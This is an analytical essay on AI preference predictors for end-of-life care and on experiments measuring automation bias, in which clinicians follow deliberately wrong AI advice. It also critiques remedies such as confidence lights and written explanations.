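*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reported the first machine-learning version of Rid and Wendler's idea. The study used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, one used the kind of information found in electronic health records, and one also used richer information about what people valued. The team trained the models on four-fifths of the sample and tested them on the rest, rotating until everyone had been in a test group. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

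According to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the study, around 800 partners took part and answered correctly about 58% of the time. Many said they didn't know. A model has to produce a prediction for everyone, so its higher accuracy may depend partly on how the team scored the "don't know" replies.

Outperforming the partners may also be too easy a test. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, which reports on the Swiss survey, found that most respondents wanted CPR. If, say, 60% did, a program that answered "yes" for everyone would score 60%, and information about individuals would have added about ten points to the best model's score. The survey may also under-represent nursing home residents, the people a care home would want to use the software for.

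Tests of language models are smaller and further from real decisions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), researchers had GPT-4 predict choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, so the test measured how well GPT-4 recovered a simulated pattern. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026) reports that such models predicted average choices with about 70% accuracy in earlier work, and treats as an open question whether GPT-4 can predict how individuals differ. Newer models may well predict choices better, but a test like this would still use synthetic patients.

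In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), fifteen adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, told a program built on GPT-4o what mattered to them and how much pain or expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each one, they decided about CPR before seeing the program's recommendation and reasoning. They said the recommendation matched what they would want in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%.

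The acceptance rate overstates the program's accuracy, because in nine of those 65 cases the person accepted a recommendation that was the opposite of what they had just chosen. The program matched people's original choices in 56 of 75 cases, or about 75%. Always guessing the choice most participants made in each scenario would have matched 53. That method requires knowing the group's choices beforehand, and 15 people are too few to settle much, but the program's personal information seems to have added little.

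The nine reversals are harder to interpret. Sim and colleagues suggest that the reasoning let people reflect on their own position. Some may have noticed something they really cared about, while others may have deferred to a fluent explanation, and the study's results don't distinguish between the two.

Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes a planned test with actual patients at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. A researcher there hopes to develop models that are right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are. The researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was right, and patients who recover may have wanted different things from those who died.

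### What a score of 70% can establish

A score like this can show that, for people resembling those in the test, a program's guesses match their answers more often than a relative's do. That would be useful, especially for a patient who has no relatives. But these tests usually compare the guesses with what a person well enough to answer said about an imagined illness, and nobody can fully check whether that is what he wants once he is ill. As Earp and colleagues explain, the patient can't be asked, may die, and might answer differently after recovering than he would have before.

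*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. A program could therefore predict a patient's current preferences correctly and still be wrong about what that patient will want months later.

Some answers about treatment preferences rest on factual mistakes. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that older Swiss adults who overestimated how many people survive CPR were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers is scored as accurate when it reproduces the misunderstanding, which a good doctor would correct before asking the patient again.

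Earp and colleagues want a predictor to recommend what fits a person's lasting values, even if the person would actually have chosen something else. If a man would have refused an intravenous drug only because needles terrified him, they think the program should still recommend the drug if it fits those values. This is reasonable, but it makes the program harder to test, because the recommendation would count as an error when compared with what he would have said.

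Earp and colleagues also cite a more impressive figure, from a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind built simulations of 1,052 people from long interviews, then gave the simulations and the people the same survey of social attitudes. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a relative score, so the share of answers the simulations got right was lower. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have been right 0.85 × 80%, or 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues are right that something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the interview study doesn't show that anyone has reached it, even for questions much less frightening than whether to have CPR.

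Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally. One program that is wrong about 30 people in 100 might recommend resuscitation for 30 who didn't want it, while another might recommend withholding it from 30 who did. The two would have the same accuracy, but few patients or families would consider them equally good.

### A correct guess is still a guess

Even if a predictor did well on all of this, Funer and Hempeler would still object that it had only inferred a preference, whereas a person who writes an advance directive has made a decision. They follow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that a competent patient's choice is "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference".

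Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. Their best reply is that if Mr Hale left no instructions, his son's guess isn't Mr Hale's act of will either, so the objection gives no reason to prefer the son's guess to the program's. The objection does give a good reason to ask Mr Hale while he can still answer, which is why Funer and Hempeler want more investment in advance care planning. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of encouragement have persuaded too few people to plan their care in advance, and they cite a review that found no evidence that such planning makes care match patients' goals more often.

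One suggestion they discuss might satisfy both sides. A predictor could draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity, for him to correct and approve. The directive would then be his own decision, provided he really considered it. However, the nine reversals in Singapore suggest that a persuasive draft could change the wishes it was meant to record.

Critics of Rid and Wendler's design also say that it uses the wrong kind of reason. It might predict that Mr Hale would refuse a ventilator because 70% of widowed men of his age and education would, but that is a fact about other men. The personalised version is meant to answer this objection by using his own words. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if Mr Hale's emails contain good evidence of what he wanted, people can read them directly, with more of their context, and that if they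 don't, the model will produce something plausible that at best reflects what people like him tend to want.

Earp and colleagues defend the model with an example that supports Marchegiani's case more than their own. The program might cite an email from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. The email is excellent evidence, but it should persuade the family by itself, and a search tool that found it would be just as useful. The other half of the dilemma also has some support. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites research in which simulations built from extensive survey answers were no more accurate than ones built from demographics alone.

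Group statistics may be more acceptable when the question is what would be best for a patient whose values nobody knows. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors for such decisions. Surrogates in these cases already have to ask what a reasonable person would want, and a survey of what people want is at least relevant to that question.

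Families might also defer to the prediction. Mr Hale's son may find it hard to say "I think Dad would want to live" when a screen shows a 78% chance that he wouldn't. Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose not to consult the program, that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflicting prediction might expose a son who is really following his own wishes. The first reply works only if the prediction is advice rather than a strong default. It also doesn't help patients without a surrogate, for whom some authors have proposed letting an algorithm decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should control how decisions are made.

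### Past wishes and present contentment

Dementia raises a problem that better prediction can't solve. Suppose that at 70 Mrs Pryce often told her daughter and wrote to friends that she would not want her life prolonged if she could no longer recognise her family. Years later she doesn't know her daughter's name, but she eats well, hums along to the radio and smiles when anyone takes her into the garden. She gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. A program trained on her letters predicts that she would refuse the antibiotics.

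The prediction may be right about what the woman wanted when she wrote the letters. One reason to follow it is that she had thought about how she wanted her life to end. Another is that nobody could plan for dementia if the plan lapsed as soon as dementia arrived. But she now seems to enjoy her days and no longer has the fear that led her to write the letters. At 70, she was also guessing what life with dementia would be like. Substituted judgement means choosing what she would choose in her present circumstances if she had capacity. It doesn't settle the matter, because lacking capacity is a large part of those circumstances.

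Relatives often face milder versions of this. In *A qualitative study of family members' perspectives regarding decision-making*, a daughter in Norway said her father had always kept to the path rather than walk across the lawn. Such things later mattered less to him, which she put down to growing old. A son in the same study took his father's refusals as a sign that something was wrong, and thought staff should try to persuade him. Either explanation could be right for a particular refusal, and someone who knows the person has to look for the cause to find out.

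Earp and colleagues want the personalised predictor to identify the values a patient held when last autonomous, though they say that people should also ask about the patient's present attitudes, which may deserve weight in their own right. They suggest that recent data could make a program more up to date than a relative. But Mrs Pryce stopped writing letters years ago, and most of the recent evidence is how she eats, sleeps and responds to people. Video could capture some of this. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give her humming relative to her letters, and a more accurate prediction of what she would have said at 70 doesn't help with that decision.

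## Experiments in which the advice is wrong

Researchers can check whether a diagnosis was right, but not whether a prediction of what Mrs Pryce would have chosen at 70 was. They can therefore take old cases with known diagnoses, insert mistakes into the advice that software appears to give, and count how many clinicians follow the wrong advice.

In the full version of this design, clinicians judge some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. Suppose they get 70% of cases right on their own, 80% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. Correct advice then raises their accuracy by 10 points, and wrong advice lowers it by 40. Researchers who leave out the unaided cases see only the 50-point gap between 80% and 30%. They can't tell how much of that gap is harm from wrong advice, because the benefit of correct advice also widens it.

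### Radiologists and nurses

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an influential early experiment on medical AI, had this gap in its design. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

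The least experienced radiologists categorised 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for the moderately experienced, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the very experienced. Experience helped, especially when the wrong suggestion made a mammogram look more worrying than it was.

The researchers acknowledged that they did not compare the results with reading without AI, according to the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been harder, although difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 60 points. The experiment used no actual AI, so better models since 2023 haven't made it obsolete, but radiologists who now work with AI every day might respond differently.

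Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, did include cases without AI help. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assess ten patients. Participants saw a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. In some conditions they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes pointing to relevant data, or both. Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients heading for an emergency than about the others.

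*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than unaided when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100% because it is measured as the difference between two ratings. For example, if unaided nurses rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for other patients, the difference would be 4. A 100% fall would remove that difference, and a 120% fall would reverse it, so that the nurses rated their concern 0.8 points higher for the non-emergency patients.

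The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, but when the screen showed a misleading prediction, the nurses consistently misjudged those patients too. The notes made little difference, even when their data didn't support the prediction. Rayo says the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

The figure of 96% to 120% applies to the worst predictions, and a typical mistake would do less damage. Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, so Morey and his colleagues think they were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. If that is right, telling nurses to stay alert would not be enough, since they would also need a way to recognise a bad prediction.

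### Doctors trained to question the software

Training in the weaknesses of AI might supply that ability. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The team randomly assigned the doctors to two groups of 22 and gave everyone six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources.

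One group got the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

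Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages probably understate how much a planted error affected a doctor who read it. Three of the second group's six recommendations were sound. If the scores cover all six cases and the groups did equally well on the sound ones, the difference on the other three was about twice the average difference. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include doctors who never saw an error.

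Training didn't fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that it may still have helped them, but without a group of untrained doctors for comparison, the trial can't show whether it did.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection to the trial. Doctors who receive wrong information tend to reason worse, whatever its source. They think Qazi and colleagues showed this general effect rather than a bias specific to machines. The trial can't rule that out, because both groups received advice labelled as ChatGPT's.

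To test whether doctors trust flawed advice more when it comes from software, researchers would need a third group who receive the same text but believe that a human colleague wrote it. If this group lost fewer points than the ChatGPT group, the difference would measure the extra trust given to software, while an equal loss would mean that the source made no difference. A fourth group with no advice would show whether doctors did worse with the flawed recommendations than with none, which the published comparison can't establish either.

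Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed identical wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whichever source was named. The result supports Zwaan and her colleagues, but it comes from one experiment, which was not a repeat of Qazi's trial with the missing group added.

For the person receiving care, the objection changes the remedy more than the harm. If Mrs Pryce's nurse would have followed a consultant's mistaken opinion as readily as a mistaken falls score, warning the nurse only about computers doesn't address the problem. The nurse needs a way to test any confident advice. She can at least ask a consultant how she reached her opinion, and the consultant may admit that she had confused Mrs Pryce with someone else.

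### How much weight is too much

A wrong answer after wrong advice doesn't by itself prove automation bias. A doctor who sensibly relies on a source that is right 95% of the time will sometimes be misled by it. To show that she relies on it too much, researchers have to compare how far she moves towards the advice with how good the advice is.

Psychologists have a measure for the first part, called the weight of advice:

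weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The software's estimate is 60%, and she revises hers to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the software's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.5. The weight ranges from 0, if she ignores the advice, to 1, if she adopts it completely.

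In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. They had limited time for half of the images. Their estimates improved overall with AI. In a statistical model of how they reached their final answers, the AI estimate had nearly as much influence as their own first one.

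Rosbach and colleagues call this influence an anchoring bias, meaning that people stay too close to a figure they have seen. But they also write that moving about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. By that standard, the experts' average reliance looks fairly reasonable.

After seeing a wrong AI estimate, experts who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues count only these reversals as automation bias, and note that earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure didn't make reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse because people relied more on the software.

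These results don't show that pathologists are far less suggestible than the radiologists in the mammography experiment, because the two experiments measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy on wrong suggestions with accuracy on right ones. The 7% refers to reversals, which can happen only when the expert starts out right and the software is wrong. A very accurate program would produce few reversals even if its users accepted every suggestion. Some of the reversals may also have happened without the software, since people who estimate percentages by eye can give different answers two weeks apart. The pathology experiment had no second round without AI to show how often that happens.

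### Beginners, experts and real work

Nearly all of these researchers looked at whether experience made a difference, and the study with the most dramatic result had the smallest sample. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reads a child's medical notes, underlines behaviour that matches the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a decision. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had finished their medical training, each reviewed four real cases, two with the program and two without.

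Overall, participants were right 57% of the time with the program and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the program was correct and 0% when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right 56% of the time when the program was correct and 67% when it was wrong. Their confidence was high whether the program was right or wrong.

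The published percentages imply that the trainees' score of 0% comes from only four decisions made with wrong advice, and that trained clinicians made six such decisions. Wrong advice can hardly have helped the trained clinicians, so their better score when the program was wrong is presumably due to chance in who saw which case. The study gives reason to worry about trainees, but it is too small to show how much more easily they are misled.

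Better support comes from a larger study that is closer to care-home work. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, describes how 223 physicians and nurses assessed whether the skin around wounds had gone soft from moisture. Correct AI advice multiplied their odds of a correct decision by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of being correct without AI to about 91%. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy, but people with longer work experience resisted it better.

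Another possibility is that many experiments find a strong bias because their participants have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared experiments on AI that explains its recommendations, of which nine had found automation bias and four had not. Five of the nine had paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave people with medical knowledge a job they would never do at work, such as labelling articles by topic. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did something like their real task, as they did in all four experiments that found none.

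This explanation is plausible because an online worker earns more by clicking quickly, while a nurse has to face the resident afterwards. But Ziadeh and Knoche arrived at it by sorting finished studies that also differed in other ways. The mammography experiment is a counterexample, since its participants were radiologists and they did very badly when the suggestions were wrong.

Ziadeh and Knoche also noticed that most of the experiments that found automation bias involved predicting the future from data that leave out much of what matters. A falls score is this kind of prediction. A care worker may know Mrs Pryce very well and still have no good way to check whether her chance of falling next month is 10% or 30%.

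### Failing to look

When wrong advice misleads a clinician and Mrs Pryce's sore heel goes untreated, the clinician may have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, which is automation bias, or may never have looked for it, which is complacency.

To measure complacency, researchers have to record people's checking directly, for instance where they look, whether they open the original record or how often they read a gauge. They also need a standard for how much checking is enough, because a nurse who rarely tests a very dependable bed sensor may be using limited time well.

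The idea grew out of laboratory work that Parasuraman and Manzey cover in their 2010 review. Volunteers supervised an automated monitor while doing other tasks. They caught fewer of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People seem to have learned from the steady performance that they could stop watching. Missed failures are only indirect evidence that they watched less, since a person can look straight at a gauge and not take in what it shows.

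Direct evidence from medicine is scarce. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot eye-tracking study that Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published in July 2026. Ten breast-screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong.

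In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed much less. With AI, they made about 6% fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47, and each was about 4% shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half. Readers may often have looked at the right place and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

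The 14 cases in which the tool raised a false alarm fit this explanation. Readers correctly cleared 39% of them with the tool and 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with AI, even though the tool displayed three marks. If readers took unmarked areas to be safe, they would raise fewer false alarms and miss more cancers. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are reportedly most prone to stop looking for other evidence when a machine labels a case as normal.

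This is at most an early indication, because there were only ten readers and all of them worked without AI first. The other experiments described here didn't record what participants looked at. Qazi and colleagues counted how many doctors opened the advice, but that measures use of the advice, not whether doctors checked it.

It is also unclear whether being busy makes people check less. In the prescribing simulation, Lyell and colleagues interrupted medical students and gave them more complex tasks, but neither change affected the number of automation-bias errors, contrary to the team's expectations. The pathologists relied more on AI when they were short of time, but nobody recorded whether they looked less carefully at the images.

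### When the help is worth having

A tool that sometimes misleads staff may still be better than no tool. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors in Lyell and colleagues' simulation, and the best predictions helped the nurses in Morey's experiment a great deal. Whether the help outweighs the harm depends on how often the advice is wrong.

Let g be the number of percentage points of accuracy that people gain from correct advice, compared with working alone, and l the number they lose to wrong advice. If a share e of the advice is wrong, the average change in accuracy is:

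average change = (1 − e) × g − e × l

This is positive only when e is below g / (g + l). With g = 10 and l = 40, as in the example at the start, the break-even error rate is 10/50, or 20%. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, people gain 9 points from the correct advice and lose 4 from the wrong advice, a net gain of 5. If three in ten are wrong, they gain 7 and lose 12, so they would do better alone.

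The nurse experiment gives rough figures for both quantities. If every prediction were either as good as the best ones or as misleading as the worst, the break-even error rate would be between about 31% and 41%. The rate is much lower when correct advice helps less. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. If correct advice raised scores by only 2 points and wrong advice still lowered them by 40, the tool would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time. In the autism study, clinicians with correct advice did slightly worse than those without any, so no error rate would be low enough, though the numbers were very small.

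The formula assumes that g and l stay the same whatever the error rate, which is true only if people don't adjust how much they rely on the tool. They do seem to adjust too little. In one experiment that Tajima cites, lay people agreed with a model's prediction about 75% of the time when its accuracy was 60%, and 82% when it was 95%. But if steady reliability makes people stop checking, improving a tool could make each remaining mistake more harmful.

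Like the accuracy scores for preference predictors, the formula counts all mistakes equally, so a tool could score better by preventing several needless doctor's visits even if it caused one missed case of sepsis.

Averages can also hide which residents the errors affect. Suppose a tool with g = 10 and l = 40 is wrong for 5% of residents overall, but for 40% of those with advanced dementia, who make up a tenth of the home's residents. Staff judgements improve by an average of 7.5 points across the home, but get worse by an average of 10 points for residents with advanced dementia. A manager who buys the tool based on its average performance would have no reason to suspect this, and these residents are the least able to complain.

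Tajima uses a simulation to estimate how accurate AI must be to keep nurses' errors below a chosen level. In the simulation, the error rate is the nurse's reliance on the AI multiplied by how often the AI is wrong. For a novice doing a highly complex task, the AI must be about 89% accurate to keep errors under 10%, and about 78% accurate to keep them under 20%.

These thresholds are less exact than they look. Tajima presents them as illustrations, and based the model's main values on lay people's predictions of speed-date results. The main version also assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is never wrong, so the tool can only do harm. Tajima tests other versions in which nurses do make mistakes, and the software could be useful only in those versions.

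### From the vignette to the care home

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are written or recorded cases with no patient present. Participants had the same information as the software, or less. Mrs Pryce's care worker has much more, because she can watch Mrs Pryce walk, ask how she feels and remember that she always scores badly after a poor night. Vignettes leave out the knowledge that would most help staff to catch a mistake, so they may exaggerate how easily wrong advice would mislead the care worker. They are closer to the situation of a registered nurse who sees a score on a screen and has little time to visit.

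The participants' answers also had no real consequences. Missing an emergency in an old record harms nobody, and participants might have been more careful with a real patient. But fear of blame could also make people follow wrong advice more often, since a nurse who expects to be held responsible for ignoring a warning has a reason to follow it that participants in these experiments did not have.

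The planted errors were far more common than those most working tools would produce. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, Qazi and colleagues altered half of one group's recommendations, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 eye-tracking cases. Frequent errors let researchers measure the harm with few participants, but they make the average effect of a tool look worse. By contrast, Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. But frequent errors also give participants more chances to become suspicious, so someone who meets one bad recommendation in 200 may be less prepared for it than someone who meets one in three.

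Participants also used the tools only briefly, for a handful of cases or a few sessions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) distinguishes the immediate effect of assistance, when a person first gets it, from the habituation effect, which is how much that effect changes with repeated use. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance it reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. The change could go in either direction, because people might come to trust a tool too much, tire of its alerts and ignore them, or learn when it tends to be wrong. A short experiment also can't show whether months of assistance weaken the skills staff would need to catch the tool's mistakes.

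None of these experiments tested care-home staff as a group. The closest participants were the nursing students with the intensive-care records and the doctors and nurses who assessed wounds. No experiment included care assistants or residents. Many of the decisions that matter most to residents also have no agreed correct answer to score staff against. Researchers could plant a false falls score and count how many nurses noticed, but none of the experiments tested whether staff notice when an accurate score leads to advice that is wrong for the resident.

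## Experiments on ways to keep people checking

A good remedy has to make staff more selective, so that they reject more of the wrong advice and still accept most of the right advice. It is easier to make them distrust all advice, but then they lose the benefit of the right advice. If a manager told nurses that the falls score was useless, they would ignore it even when it could have prevented a broken hip. Trials that plant errors in some cases and leave others sound can measure how staff respond to both wrong and right advice, but several published results combine the two in a single score.

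### A warning light beside the advice

The team that had tested AI-trained doctors in Pakistan then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the doctors could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two behavioural nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. The first nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind the doctors that it makes mistakes. The second was an accuracy rating for the recommendation on the screen, with a coloured light.

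*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, explains how the light works. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange otherwise. If ChatGPT were right 90% of the time, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

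Doctors who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the drop in the team's earlier trial, where planted errors lowered doctors' scores by 14 points, although the two trials made different comparisons and used different versions of ChatGPT. Doctors in both groups had already trained in using language models, so the nudges improved scores beyond what training had achieved.

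The trial's abstract gives only one overall difference, which doesn't show whether the nudged doctors rejected more of the flawed recommendations or made better use of the sound ones. The design also can't show which of the two nudges helped, because the same doctors saw both.

The light may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so none of the three models was rating its own mistakes. When ChatGPT-5.1 makes a mistake, one of the three raters is the same model, and the other two may miss the same errors. The average rating could then be high for a wrong answer, and a doctor who had learned to rely on the light might check that answer less carefully than a doctor who had never had one.

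The registry entry lists no measure of time, so it is unclear how much time this would take doctors. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) also gives a reason to wait for a test in working clinics. It describes six nudges built into an electronic record system to bring the care of older adults with diabetes closer to guidelines. In a pilot at two clinics, the nudges improved adherence by about 5 percentage points, but the full randomised trial found no effect. The comparison is loose, because these nudges steered doctors towards a particular choice and did not ask them to check anything.

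### When an explanation helps

An explanation should let people check the reasoning behind a recommendation. It can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, especially to people who can't judge it.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI help, and the AI was wrong about two. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

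With the prediction alone, people's accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With the written explanation, it rose by 13.4 and fell by 21.1. Heat maps and similar images had effects between these two on both measures. The written explanations rarely described signs that weren't there. More often, they applied vague criteria to partly visible features, for example describing the two halves of a harmless mole as mismatched.

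By the break-even formula from the previous experiments, g / (g + l), showing the AI's prediction without an explanation helps on average if fewer than 37% of predictions are wrong, and showing it with one helps if fewer than 39% are. These thresholds are close, so people given explanations were hardly more selective and mostly just followed the AI more. Since the AI was right about ten images in twelve, this raised their average gain from 4.8 points to 7.7. But a patient whose melanoma the AI had called harmless would have been better off without the explanation, because it made people more likely to follow the wrong prediction.

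Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. AI help raised the share of correct first answers by 21.5 percentage points. The bare prediction helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), though that difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely affected the doctors' accuracy. Xu says in Zewe's MIT News report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

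This may be true, but the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who replaced her own wrong answer with the software's wrong answer would have looked unaffected. Xu and colleagues found more "deferential" participants among medical students doing the same task. They applied this label to people who were right only when the AI was right, but it also fits someone who doesn't recognise the disease. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did have accuracy to lose, and they did much worse when the suggestions were wrong.

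Written explanations helped the doctors judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without any AI. This could be useful because a doctor who knows she may be wrong can ask a colleague.

The form of the explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

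Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group. The plain answer added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't show this clearly. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same answer as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer.

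The advantage of step-by-step reasoning seems to have come largely from cases where GPT-4 was right. Radiologists agreed with correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time when they saw the steps, compared with 81% to 90% when they saw the plain answer. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it had to set out its reasoning, instead of 15. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

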